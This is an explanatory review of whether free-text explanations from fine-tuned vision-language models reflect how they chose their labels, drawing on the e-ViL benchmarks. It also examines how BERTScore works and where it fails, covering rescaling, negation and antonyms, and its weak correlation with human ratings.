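# Do free-text explanations from fine-tuned vision-language models reflect how they chose their labels, and what can BERTScore tell us about it?

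## What does it mean for an explanation to reflect a model's reasoning?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text or a label. Developers usually train such a model first on a very large, general collection of images and text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of one particular task. Some fine-tuned models produce both a label, which is the model's answer, and a free-text explanation, which gives a reason for that label in a sentence or more of ordinary language. Researchers check the label against the correct one, and they commonly score the explanation by its similarity to one written by a person. It is unclear what that similarity can reveal about how the model arrived at its label.

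### The task and the datasets

*Visual Entailment* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2019) introduced a task that illustrates the setup well. The model receives a photograph and a sentence, called the hypothesis, and has to pick one of three labels. The label is entailment if the image gives enough evidence to conclude that the hypothesis is true, contradiction if it gives enough evidence to conclude that the hypothesis is false, and neutral otherwise.

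*e-ViL* (Kayser et al., 2021), a benchmark for models that explain their answers about images, includes an item with the hypothesis "The people are flying kites at the beach." The correct label is contradiction, and the human explanation reads "construction site is different from the beach". A human-written explanation used for scoring is called a reference explanation. For the same item, one model produced "People cannot be flying kites while they are standing on a street." People can fly kites on a street, so the sentence works better as a description of the photograph than as an argument for the label. Another model produced "People cannot be flying and flying at the same time."

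The kite item comes from e-SNLI-VE, a dataset of over 430,000 items that Kayser and colleagues assembled from older datasets. Most of its explanations come from *e-SNLI*, for which Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) paid people to explain the relation between two sentences. A photograph later replaced the first sentence, which left some errors in the dataset.

*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced VQA-X, another dataset that comes up often in this field. Each item has a photograph, a question, an answer and a short explanation. In one item, the question is "What sport are they playing?", the answer is "tennis", and the human explanation is that the players are holding tennis rackets inside the court. Each training question has at least one human explanation, and each test question has three. The explanations average about nine words.

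*From Recognition to Cognition* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced VCR, which uses movie stills with tags marking the people. Its questions require more guesswork about the scene. For example, one question asks "What is 1 doing?" The answer is that person 1 is confronting person 3, and the explanation is that 3 looks uncomfortable and 1 looks unhappy. Crowd workers wrote the questions, answers and explanations. In the original task, models chose both the answer and the explanation from multiple options. Kayser and colleagues changed the task so that the model has to write the explanation.

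During fine-tuning, the human explanations serve as the text to imitate. Camburu and colleagues, working with text alone, trained one of their models to minimise a weighted sum of two errors:

L_total = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation

The first error is large when the model gives a low probability to the correct label, and the second when it gives a low probability to the words of the human explanation. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two errors. The formula does not compare the explanation with the computation that produced the label.

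In the vision-language models in the e-ViL benchmark, one component predicts the answer and another then writes an explanation, using some combination of the image, the text and the predicted answer. A model's explanation can plainly contradict its label. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*, Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef (2025) tested Llama 3.2 Vision, a model with 11 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, it labelled the hypothesis "A woman carrying a stick" a contradiction, but explained that the image gave sufficient evidence that the woman was carrying a stick.

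### Convincing, true and faithful

Most disagreements between a label and its explanation are harder to spot than that one, and finding them requires some definitions. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that earlier work had often conflated: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still relies on this distinction and adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps people do what they are trying to do.

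*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) defines a reasoning process as the inputs and the function that the network applies to them to get an output, so "reasoning" need not resemble human deliberation. On this definition, a faithful explanation communicates the inputs or operations that most strongly determined the label and leaves out anything irrelevant to it.

An explanation can also describe the image accurately or inaccurately. Kayser and colleagues asked people to mark the shortcomings of explanations from four models, using only items the model had answered correctly. Depending on the model, the annotators marked 16% to 25% of the explanations as untrue to the image.

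Truth is also different from visual grounding, which is the degree to which a label or an explanation depends on what the image shows. A model that mentions rackets whenever the answer is "tennis" will usually describe the image correctly, whether or not it used the image. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), a study of how models reason about persuasive images, assesses whether an explanation is grounded in the image separately from whether it is consistent with the model's decision.

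These properties can diverge. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs running across a field, and the hypothesis is "The dogs are sleeping." A model outputs the correct label, contradiction, and the explanation "The dogs are running, so they cannot be asleep." Suppose also that the label came entirely from the word "sleeping", so the model would have output contradiction even for a photograph of two dogs asleep on a rug. The explanation is then unfaithful, even though it is convincing and true of the image. The image may well have shaped the explanation, since the hypothesis doesn't mention running, but it had no influence on the label.

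This is a realistic supposition. The hypotheses in e-SNLI-VE come from SNLI, a text dataset whose crowd workers had to write false sentences about photo captions, and saying that the subject is sleeping is a quick way to contradict almost any activity. According to *HypoNLI* (2020), 97.5% of the SNLI hypotheses that fit a pattern combining "dog" and "sleeping" are labeled contradiction. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier that was given only the hypothesis and labeled 67% of SNLI test items correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the visual version of the dataset inherits this bias.

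Now suppose that a second model, given the same photograph and hypothesis, mistakes the grass for water. It outputs contradiction and the explanation "The dogs are swimming, so they are not asleep." The explanation is false, but if the mistake led the model to choose contradiction, it is faithful, and a developer could learn a lot from it. Someone looking at the photograph would find the explanation implausible, while someone who had only the text might find it plausible.

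A faithful explanation from the first model would have been something like "The sentence contains the word 'sleeping'." This is a terrible reason to believe that the dogs are awake, and people asked whether it justifies the label would probably mark it down. It would also look very little like a human reference. The explanation would therefore get a low score even though it accurately described what the model did.

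Real cases are rarely this clear-cut, which is one reason Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read only approximates a large computation, so on some inputs it will differ from what the model did. A single counterexample therefore shows only that an explanation method is imperfect, which was almost certain beforehand. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather know how faithful explanations are for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

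Ambsdorf gives an example that sits somewhere in the middle. A model answers "tennis" and explains that the people are holding tennis rackets, which participants found convincing. An estimate of which parts of the image mattered suggests that the explanation drew on the rackets, while the answer also drew on the people and the court, particularly the net. Ambsdorf calls the explanation unfaithful because it leaves so much out. On a graded view it seems fairer to say that it is partly faithful: it names something that contributed to the answer, but a reader would wrongly infer that the answer depended mainly on the rackets. (All of this assumes that the estimate itself is reliable, an assumption that Ambsdorf states openly.)

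### What a human reference can and cannot record

The reference explanations are people's accounts of why an answer is right. Camburu and colleagues gave annotators two sentences and the correct label, and asked why the sentences were related in that way. According to *Attentive Explanations* (2017), an earlier paper on the dataset, the VQA-X annotators saw an image, a question and an answer, and wrote what should follow the word "because". These explanations cannot describe the reasoning of a model that did not yet exist, and Kayser and colleagues note in passing that the human explanation is "invariant to the model".

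Comparing an explanation with a reference cannot show whether the explanation is faithful. Two models could output the same label and the same explanation, "The dogs are running, so they cannot be asleep," when the first chose the label by detecting running dogs and the second chose it from the word "sleeping". Only the first model's explanation is faithful, but any score computed from the explanation and the reference must be the same for both models, because both texts are the same. A better similarity score would not help, since neither text contains the information that distinguishes the models.

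Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply faithful explanations for a model to learn from. Jacovi and Goldberg cite models trained on human explanations as a case where plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. The fine-tuned models here fit that description rather well.

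The problem is clearer when a model gets the label wrong, because the reference explanation then supports an answer that the model did not give. The e-ViL benchmark handles this by averaging explanation scores only over items with correct answers, on the simplifying assumption that an explanation of a wrong answer is always false. That is sensible if the aim is to find good justifications. But people often want to know how a model reached a wrong answer, and an explanation can describe that process faithfully.

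Similarity to a human reference can be indirect evidence of faithfulness if the model solves the task the way people do, because a human explanation would then describe its computation fairly well. Someone would first have to show by other means that the model works this way, and the 67% figure for SNLI is a reason not to assume it does. The reference can help us judge plausibility, since it is an example of a reason that a person found worth giving, but other reasons might have served as well.

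### Why the difference matters

An unfaithful explanation is a problem when people use it to decide whether to trust a label, though it may do no harm to someone who only wants the right answer and gets it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual basis. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it hides the real basis behind an acceptable one. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) raises the same worry about vision-language models, whose fluent explanations may not reflect what caused the answer.

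People who cannot see the image are especially vulnerable to misleading explanations. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan et al., 2025), written with blind and low-vision users in mind, describes a model that was asked what time of day a photograph showed. It answered "Noon" and cited a clock on a building, the lighting and the shadows. The correct answer was afternoon, and the explanation never gave the time on the clock. In the paper's user study, participants judged a model's answers without seeing the images. They believed wrong answers less often, by 15.4 percentage points, when they were shown scores for the quality of each explanation, including whether it matched the image.

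That result is useful, but it concerns whether answers are correct, and an explanation that helps users isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a deliberately silly system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the content-word highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

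Pitta and colleagues report that their fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 Vision labelled 83.3% of the e-SNLI-VE test items correctly, and that its explanations reached 89.2% on BERTScore. BERTScore measures the similarity of two texts by matching numerical representations of their words in context. It is an open question whether we can infer anything from that score about how the model chose its labels.

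## How does BERTScore compare an explanation with a human one?

BERTScore takes only the human-written explanation (the reference) and the model's explanation (the candidate) as inputs, so the calculation doesn't use the image or the label. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) proposed the metric as a general way to score machine-generated text and tested it mainly on translations. Researchers who study explanations began using it later.

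### Counting shared words

Older metrics count the words or n-grams (runs of consecutive words) that two texts share. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the candidate's n-grams occur in the reference, with a penalty for very short candidates. The measures in *ROUGE* (2004), intended for summaries, mostly count how much of the reference occurs in the candidate. METEOR compares single words but also accepts matching stems, synonyms and listed paraphrases. CIDEr, designed for image captions, gives more weight to rarer n-grams.

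These metrics often score paraphrases too low. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the reference is "people like foreign cars". "Consumers prefer imported cars" means nearly the same thing, but BLEU and METEOR both give a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad", which shares its first two words with the reference. The same problem arises when scoring explanations, because two explanations can give equally good reasons in different words. "The animals are racing across the grass" is as good a reason as "the dogs are running" for concluding that two dogs are awake.

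Zhang and colleagues also wanted to fix how n-gram metrics handle word order. When A and B are long phrases, changing "A because B" to "B because A" swaps cause and effect but leaves most short n-grams intact. BLEU therefore barely penalises the swap, which is a problem when the text is meant to be an explanation.

### The calculation

BERTScore first splits both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model then turns each token into a contextual embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that depends on both the token and the words around it. For example, "court" gets different embeddings in a sentence about tennis and a sentence about judges.

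The next step compares every token in the reference with every token in the candidate, using the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and could in principle fall to −1. Each token is then paired with the most similar token in the other text, wherever in the sentence that token stands, and several tokens may share the same partner. Averaging the similarities of these best matches over the reference gives recall, and averaging them over the candidate gives precision. If r_i is the embedding of the i-th token in the reference, c_j the embedding of the j-th token in the candidate, and |r| and |c| the numbers of tokens, then:

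Recall = (1/|r|) · Σ_i max_j cos(r_i, c_j)

Precision = (1/|c|) · Σ_j max_i cos(r_i, c_j)

F1 = 2 · Precision · Recall / (Precision + Recall)

Recall drops when the candidate leaves out something in the reference, and precision drops when it adds something the reference lacks. F1 combines the two, and people usually mean F1 when they say "the BERTScore". When an item has several references, as the VQA-X test questions do, researchers usually score the candidate against each one and keep the highest score.

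In these formulas "the" counts as much as "sleeping". An optional weighting, called inverse document frequency or idf, gives more influence to tokens that few of the references contain:

idf(w) = −log(share of references that contain w)

Weighted recall = Σ_i idf(r_i) · max_j cos(r_i, c_j) / Σ_i idf(r_i)

Zhang and colleagues found that this weighting helped with image captions but made little consistent difference for translations. The software leaves it off by default.

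For English, BERTScore's default language model is RoBERTa-large, which has 24 layers. Each layer produces its own embedding of every token, and BERTScore uses the ones from layer 17. Zhang and colleagues chose that layer because its scores agreed best with human ratings of translations from a 2016 competition. The *BERTScore* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, now recommends a different model, DeBERTa, because its scores agree better with people's, though RoBERTa-large remains the default.

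BERTScore is also fast to compute, which probably explains some of its popularity. Zhang and colleagues processed 192.5 sentence pairs per second on a single graphics card. At that rate, scoring the 14,740 test items in e-SNLI-VE would take less than a minute and a half.

### Two sentences that contradict each other

Suppose a person explains a label with "the man is awake" and a model writes "the man is sleeping". The similarities below are invented but within the range RoBERTa-large tends to produce.

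| Token in the reference | Best match in the candidate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| the | the | 0.98 |
| man | man | 0.97 |
| is | is | 0.97 |
| awake | sleeping | 0.85 |

The identical words have similarities slightly below 1 because their contexts differ. The four similarities add up to 3.77, so recall is 3.77 / 4 = 0.9425. Both sentences have four tokens and the matches are the same in both directions, so precision and F1 are also 0.9425.

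The two sentences cannot both be true of the same man at the same moment. Counting exact matches would have given three words out of four, or 0.75. BERTScore comes out higher because it gives "sleeping" substantial credit for resembling "awake". This partial credit is what lets "imported" match "foreign", and it is hard to have one without the other: "awake" and "sleeping" are both words for a person's state and turn up in similar sentences. (There is direct evidence on how BERTScore handles antonyms and negation, and it bears out the worry.)

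The problem is worse in longer explanations, because one mismatched word lowers the average less. In a nine-word explanation, roughly the VQA-X average, eight words matching at 0.97 and one at 0.85 would give a score of 0.957, even though the two texts disagree on the key point. A correct paraphrase with few words in common, such as "his eyes are open", could easily score lower.

The idf weighting would help a little here. If 900 of 1,000 reference explanations contained "the", 700 contained "is", 250 contained "man" and 5 contained "awake", then "awake" would carry about three quarters of the total weight, and recall would fall from 0.94 to about 0.88. Recall could not fall below 0.85 under any weighting, because that is the lowest similarity in the table.

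### Why 0.94 is less impressive than it looks

Although a cosine can be anything from −1 to 1, BERTScores computed with RoBERTa-large often lie between 0.85 and 0.95, according to *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by three of the metric's creators. Someone who reads 0.94 as an exam mark will therefore get the wrong impression. Baseline rescaling is a linear correction intended to make the numbers easier to read:

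Rescaled score = (X − b) / (1 − b)

Here X is the raw score and b is the average raw score of sentences paired at random. To find b, Zhang and colleagues scored random pairs of sentences from the web (a million according to the paper, half a million according to the note). After rescaling, the average random pair scores 0, a perfect match still scores 1, and pairs that do worse than the average random pair score below 0.

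The documentation on PyPI includes an example from which we can recover b for the default English settings. A raw F1 of 0.959333 becomes 0.759045 after rescaling, so:

(0.959333 − b) / (1 − b) = 0.759045

b = (0.959333 − 0.759045) / (1 − 0.759045) ≈ 0.831

The sentences about the man therefore get a rescaled score of (0.9425 − 0.831) / (1 − 0.831), or about 0.66, which is lower than 0.94 but still respectable. Although the sentences contradict each other, they score almost the same as one German-to-English translation system in Zhang and colleagues' paper, which averaged 0.9433 raw and 0.6642 rescaled.

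Rescaling subtracts the same constant from every score and divides by the same positive number, so it doesn't change which of two explanations scores higher or how well the scores correlate with human ratings. With b at 0.831, it multiplies every difference by about six. A one-point gap between two models becomes a gap of about six points, and any noise in the scores grows by the same factor.

The value of b depends on the language model and the layer. Zhang and colleagues used a multilingual version of BERT to score translations into German, and rescaling lowered one system's average from 0.8674 to 0.6558, which implies a b of about 0.61. With those settings, a raw score of 0.87 rescales to roughly the same value as 0.94 does under the English default. Raw scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the settings match, and they often differ. *AesCanvas* (2026), a recent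 benchmark for written critiques of images, uses a smaller DeBERTa model without rescaling. The software prints a code that records the settings, and the developers ask researchers in the documentation to publish it. If Pitta and colleagues used the English defaults, the 89.2% for their fine-tuned model would become about 36% after rescaling.

Unrelated explanations can also have a rescaled score above zero. The zero point comes from random pairs of text from all over the web, whereas two explanations from the same dataset share a style and much of their vocabulary even when they describe different photographs. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in answers to questions on Reddit. Five language models had raw F1 scores between 85.3% and 86.6% when their answers were compared with people's replies. When Krishnappa and colleagues shuffled the answers, so that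 each was scored against replies to a different question, the average was still 84.3%. Rescaling widened the gap, but the shuffled answers still averaged 13.8%, compared with 19.8% to 26.6% for the real ones. One likely reason is that each answer was scored against a median of 14 replies and kept only its best score, which gives even an irrelevant answer several chances to match something.

Krishnappa and colleagues recommend reporting a shuffled baseline alongside the score. For explanations, this would be easy to compute by comparing each one with the reference for another photograph. The shuffled explanations would probably score well above zero, because so many items in e-SNLI-VE involve a man or a woman doing something outdoors.

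### What the original tests covered

Pitta and colleagues say they chose BERTScore because it is "highly correlated with human evaluations", and cite Zhang and colleagues. The evidence in that paper comes from the outputs of 363 systems: 351 that translated text and 12 that wrote image captions. Most of the impressive correlations concern averages over a whole system's output. For the 16 systems that translated German into English in a 2018 competition, the correlation between average F1 and the average human rating was 0.999. (Other languages were less kind. The figure for Turkish into English was 0.499, with only five systems to compare.)

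Agreement was much weaker on individual sentences. For the same German-to-English task, Zhang and colleagues report a Kendall correlation of 0.550. Ties aside, this means F1 and the human raters put about 78% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for guessing. The drop from 0.999 to 0.550 exaggerates the difference because the two coefficients are on different scales, but 78% is still far from near-perfect agreement. BLEU did worse than BERTScore, with a correlation of 0.415.

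Averages are more reliable than individual scores because individual errors cancel out. Suppose model A's explanations should score 0.01 higher than model B's on average, and individual scores vary around each model's average with a standard deviation of 0.05. If we compare one explanation from each model, A's will score higher only about 56% of the time. If we average over 1,000 explanations from each, A will almost certainly score higher. The metric would look excellent for ranking the two models, even though we could learn very little from it about any particular explanation.

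Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*, warns against assuming that a metric that ranks systems reliably also scores individual sentences reliably. Another reason the two can differ, Wei suggests, is that a metric might penalise terrible output but be unable to tell average output from good output. Such a metric can still rank systems correctly if the worse ones produce more terrible sentences. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of research on automatic metrics, also cites evidence that they work better for systems than for sentences.

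A larger test set averages out errors that point in different directions, but if a metric consistently scores one kind of text too high, more data only makes the wrong answer more stable. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, checked how often BERTScore picked the wrong system out of two, as judged by human ratings. It was wrong for about 10% of pairs of translation systems but for 33% of pairs of summarisation systems, and nearly all of the error was consistent bias. So good results on translation don't guarantee good results elsewhere. Free-text explanations are even less like translation than summaries are, because a translator has to preserve a given meaning, while someone explaining a label can choose among several good reasons.

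Length is one possible source of bias. In the Reddit study, the five language models appeared to differ in BERTScore, but most of the difference disappeared when Krishnappa and colleagues adjusted for the number of words in each answer. A fine-tuned model that has learned to write explanations as short as the human ones might likewise score higher because of their length.

Image captions are the closest of BERTScore's original tests to explanations of photographs, and the results there depended heavily on whether precision, recall or F1 was used. Zhang and colleagues compared the scores of 12 captioning systems with the percentage of each system's captions that people judged at least as good as a human caption. Recall had a correlation of 0.888 with that percentage, F1 0.322 and precision −0.105. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the judges mainly wanted captions to mention the main objects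 in the picture, which recall rewards. They still recommend F1 overall because it was the most dependable choice for translation, so studies of explanations that report F1 use a score that matched human judgments of captions poorly.

Zhang and colleagues also tested BERTScore on pairs of sentences built to be misleading, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". A genuine paraphrase got a higher F1 than a false one about 69% of the time, compared with 53% for BLEU and 50% for chance. This improvement supports the claim that contextual embeddings capture something about word order, but the false paraphrase still scored higher almost a third of the time.

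A translation example from the BERTScore paper shows how wrong a single score can be. The reference said that a big obstacle to getting a job was not knowing German, but the candidate said English. Human raters ranked this translation 558th out of 560, while BERTScore ranked it 131st. BERTScore could likewise overrate an explanation that names the wrong object or action, because many of the other words would still match well. However, none of the 363 systems wrote explanations. *e-ViL* compared automatic scores with people's ratings of explanations and found much weaker agreement than the translation results would suggest.

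## What does a high BERTScore miss, and do people agree with it?

Researchers have found several kinds of text that BERTScore handles badly. Most of their tests use translations, because people can usually agree on which of two translations is wrong. But the problems come from BERTScore's embeddings and how it matches them, so they should also affect scores for explanations.

### Why bad text can still score high

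Zhang and colleagues suggest that raw scores may sit in such a narrow band because of the geometry of the embeddings. The vectors tend to point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy, so even tokens with unrelated meanings tend to have a high cosine rather than one near zero.

*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) traces it to a few "rogue" dimensions, positions in the vector whose values are so large that they dominate the cosine. For example, suppose two tokens have the three-dimensional vectors (9, 1, 2) and (9, 2, −1). Their cosine is 81/86, or about 0.94, but without the first dimension, where both have a 9, it would be 0.

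Newer models have the same problem. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) covers nineteen encoders (models that turn text into vectors). When the vectors were crowded together, cosine similarity did worse than measures that keep a few dimensions from dominating the score.

Baseline rescaling doesn't fix this problem, because it only adjusts the final score. A fix would have to change the vectors before matching, for example by putting every dimension on the same scale.

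In release notes on PyUp, a Python package tracker, BERTScore's developers acknowledge that good and bad examples get very similar scores, but say the metric still ranks them correctly. *Pass or Fail?* (2026), a test on Greek examinations, suggests that answers of very different quality can get similar BERTScores. It scored language models' answers to open-ended questions with BERTScore and with another language model acting as an examiner. Average BERTScores stayed between 64% and 71%. The examiner gave one model 31% on one set of exams and another model 83% on a different set, while their BERTScores were 66% and 69%. A completely wrong mathematics answer got a BERTScore of 0.70 but a 0 from the examiner.

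A metric can have this problem and still correlate well with human ratings, because correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of whether simplified legal sentences keep their meaning, reports that BERTScore had the second-highest correlation with human ratings among the metrics compared. Yet BERTScore was higher than the human rating in 82% of cases.

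### Opposites and negations

Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, changed a word or two by hand in 100 restaurant reviews. In "But the staff was so horrible to us", for example, replacing "us" with "him" was a harmless change, while replacing "horrible" with "nice" was a critical one. The average BERTScores for harmless and critical changes differed by no more than three points, and the reviews with a critical change still averaged 0.85. In another review, changing the description of the pizza from best to worst scored 0.86, while changing "thin crusted pizza" to "thin layer pizza" scored 0.90.

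This probably happens because models like BERT learn by predicting hidden words from the words around them. "Horrible" and "nice" both fit easily into a sentence about how the staff treated someone, so the model gives them similar embeddings. A second study, *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues, 2021), plotted the embeddings of two sentences that differed only in the words "happiness" and "anger". The two words lay close together, and the sentences had a BERTScore of 0.85.

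The same study used 300 tweets whose machine translations got only the sentiment wrong and 100 whose translations got it right. Native speakers wrote references that kept as much of the machine's wording as possible, and they rated how well each translation conveyed the original feeling. BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore all had correlations of 0.39 or less with those ratings. This was a deliberately hard test, since the references differed from the faulty translations almost only in the words that conveyed the sentiment. BERTScore did better on ordinary English tweets in the earlier study, where its average score fell steadily as the sentiment errors got worse.

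A negation can be even harder to notice, because it may add only one word. Suppose the reference is "the dogs are sleeping" and the model writes "the dogs are not sleeping". Every token in the reference has a near-perfect match, so recall barely changes. If identical words have a similarity of 0.97 and "not" has a best match of 0.88, precision is 0.952 and F1 is 0.96.

In principle, contextual embeddings could help BERTScore detect negation, because adding "not" could shift the vectors of all the other words. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) reviews evidence that the shift is too small. In one experiment it describes, BERT filled a gap in a sentence with the same category word whether or not the sentence contained "not". In another, researchers altered sentences in several ways, including negation, and gradually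 increased the damage. The metrics' scores fell for the other kinds of damage but stayed relatively high for negated sentences.

BERTScore does usually react to such errors, however. In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) tested 14 metrics on good English translations, introducing one error at a time from 35 kinds, such as changing "relieve the pain" to "relieve the pleasure". According to Anschütz and colleagues, BERTScore was the most sensitive of those metrics to negations and antonyms, but its sensitivities of 0.21 and 0.15 were low compared with its reactions to other errors. The score therefore tends to fall when such an error changes the meaning, but by much less than the change warrants.

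This is a problem for visual entailment, where explanations for "entailment" and "contradiction" may differ by a single "not". Karpinska and colleagues also found BERTScore relatively insensitive to changes in gender, which matters because many of the photographs show a man or a woman doing something.

### Shared wording and extra words

If two explanations are equally good, the one worded more like the reference generally scores higher. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* (Hanna and Bojar, 2021) tested whether this advantage is large enough for a wrong sentence to outscore a right one.

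Their first dataset contains German sentences, each with two correct English translations and one or two faulty ones. They compared one correct translation with each of the others and checked whether the second correct translation scored highest. It did 75.5% of the time with BERTScore and 36.2% of the time with BLEU.

In the second dataset, each item has a faulty machine translation, a corrected version of it, and a separate translation made from the German. Hanna and Bojar first used the separate translation as the reference. BERTScore gave the corrected version a higher score than the faulty one at least 97% of the time for every type of error. They then used the corrected version as the reference and compared the scores of the other two translations. The faulty translation now shared most of its wording with the reference. For most types of error, BERTScore gave the separate, correct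 translation the higher score only 44% to 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

The size of the scores is also striking. On average, the two correct translations in that dataset had a rescaled BERTScore of 0.587 when compared with each other. In a third dataset, of essays by people learning English, sentences with five errors left in them averaged 0.812 against a corrected version. Fixing all five errors raised the average only to 0.821. (The first comparison is between different datasets, so it is only suggestive.)

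Fine-tuned explanation models have a similar advantage to the faulty translation, because they have learned to imitate the phrasing of the references. In one example from *e-ViL*, the hypothesis is that a lady owns a store, and the photograph doesn't show whether she does. Two models gave explanations beginning "Just because a lady is". One continued with "holding a book" and the other with "working at a store", and both ended by saying that this doesn't make her the owner. Only three or four words in each sentence depend on the photograph, so a mistake in those words would lower the BERTScore only slightly.

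Hanna and Bojar conclude that BERTScore may be better suited to comparing very different systems than closely related ones. I would also be cautious about using it to compare a model's explanations before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning teaches the model the references' style as well as the task, so some of the improvement in BERTScore could come from style alone.

In practice, wording also explains a lot of the variation in BERTScore. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) compares pairs of feedback comments on students' writing and reports that BERTScore had a correlation of 0.88 with ROUGE-L and 0.78 with BLEU, both of which count shared words. On such texts, BERTScore therefore often ranks pairs in much the same order as a far simpler method. This isn't necessarily a fault, because comments that mean the same thing tend to share words.

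BERTScore also penalises extra words only slightly. If the embeddings stayed fixed, making an explanation longer could never lower recall, because each reference token would have more possible matches. Precision would usually fall, but not by much, since even irrelevant words have a best match with a similarity of about 0.85. For example, if a nine-token explanation has precision and recall of 0.94, adding one untrue word whose best match has a similarity of 0.86 lowers precision to 0.932 and F1 to 0.936. A study that reported only recall would not penalise the addition at all. The effect of length in the Reddit study suggests that this problem also arises in practice.

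### Good reasons that the reference doesn't mention

The opposite mistake is to give a good explanation a low score. Kayser and colleagues show why explanations are hard to score with the example of a question about whether a girl is happy. One person might say that she has a big smile, and another that her team has just scored a goal. Both reasons support the answer "yes", but they have almost no content in common.

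Translations can run into this even when their meanings are close. In Saadany and Orăsan's study, one reference began "Sweetie like clouds" and the translation began "My love is like clouds". The rest of the sentence was identical and the annotators found no error in the sentiment, but the BERTScore was 0.52. A translation that turned happiness into anger scored 0.89. (A score of 0.52 is far below the usual raw range for RoBERTa-large, so they probably used rescaling or a different model.)

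Having several references, as VQA-X does, helps because one of them may give the model's reason. But the more a question invites speculation, the less likely a few references are to cover all the good explanations. One VCR question asks what would happen if one person gave another a bottle of wine. The reference answer is that the recipient would drink until he was drunk, and the reference explanation is that he is sad and sad people tend to drink too much. If there were empty glasses on the table, a model could point to them to defend the same answer and score badly.

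### How people rated the explanations

Kayser and colleagues tested whether these errors are rare in practice by comparing automatic scores with people's ratings of explanations from four models on e-SNLI-VE, VQA-X and VCR.

Each crowd worker first saw an image with a question or hypothesis and chose the answer. This made them think about the problem, and the researchers discarded the ratings of anyone who chose wrongly. The worker then read two explanations, one from a model and one from the dataset, without knowing which was which, and said whether each one justified the answer, given the image and the question. "Yes" counted as 1, "weak yes" as 2/3, "weak no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0. The instructions recommended thinking of an explanation before reading the two provided, and warned that merely restating the answer did not count.

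The researchers sampled 300 explanations for each model on each dataset, only from items the model had answered correctly, and asked three people to rate each one. Of these 3,600 explanations, they excluded 34 because all three raters had chosen the wrong answer, which left 3,566.

These ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. The workers could see the image, though, so an explanation that described it wrongly would probably lose marks.

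The table shows the Spearman correlation between each metric and the ratings. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The BLEURT metric also uses a language model, but its developers trained it on human ratings of translations.

| Metric | All datasets | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |
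| METEOR | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 |
| BLEURT | 0.248 | 0.338 | 0.208 | 0.128 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |

BERTScore has the highest correlation overall, but the correlation for METEOR, which dates from 2005, is almost as high. METEOR does slightly better on VQA-X and BLEURT slightly better on e-SNLI-VE. The correlation depends far more on the dataset than on which of these three metrics is used. Kayser and colleagues think VCR is hardest because its explanations are more complex and speculative, so there are more ways to explain the same thing.

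### What a correlation of 0.189 allows

The correlation on e-SNLI-VE is statistically significant (p < 0.001), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But with about 1,200 rated explanations per dataset, even a weak correlation would reach that level of significance.

To see how weak the correlation is, we can pick two e-SNLI-VE explanations at random and guess that people prefer the one with the higher BERTScore. If the scores and ratings roughly follow a bell curve, and we ignore ties, a Spearman correlation of 0.189 means the guess would be right about 56% of the time. The figure is 65% for VQA-X and 55% for VCR. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, and BERTScore was right about 78% of the time on the German-to-English translations.

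Filtering by BERTScore doesn't help much either. On the same assumptions, if a developer kept only the 10% of explanations with the highest scores, about 64% of them would have a human rating above the median, compared with 50% of a random selection.

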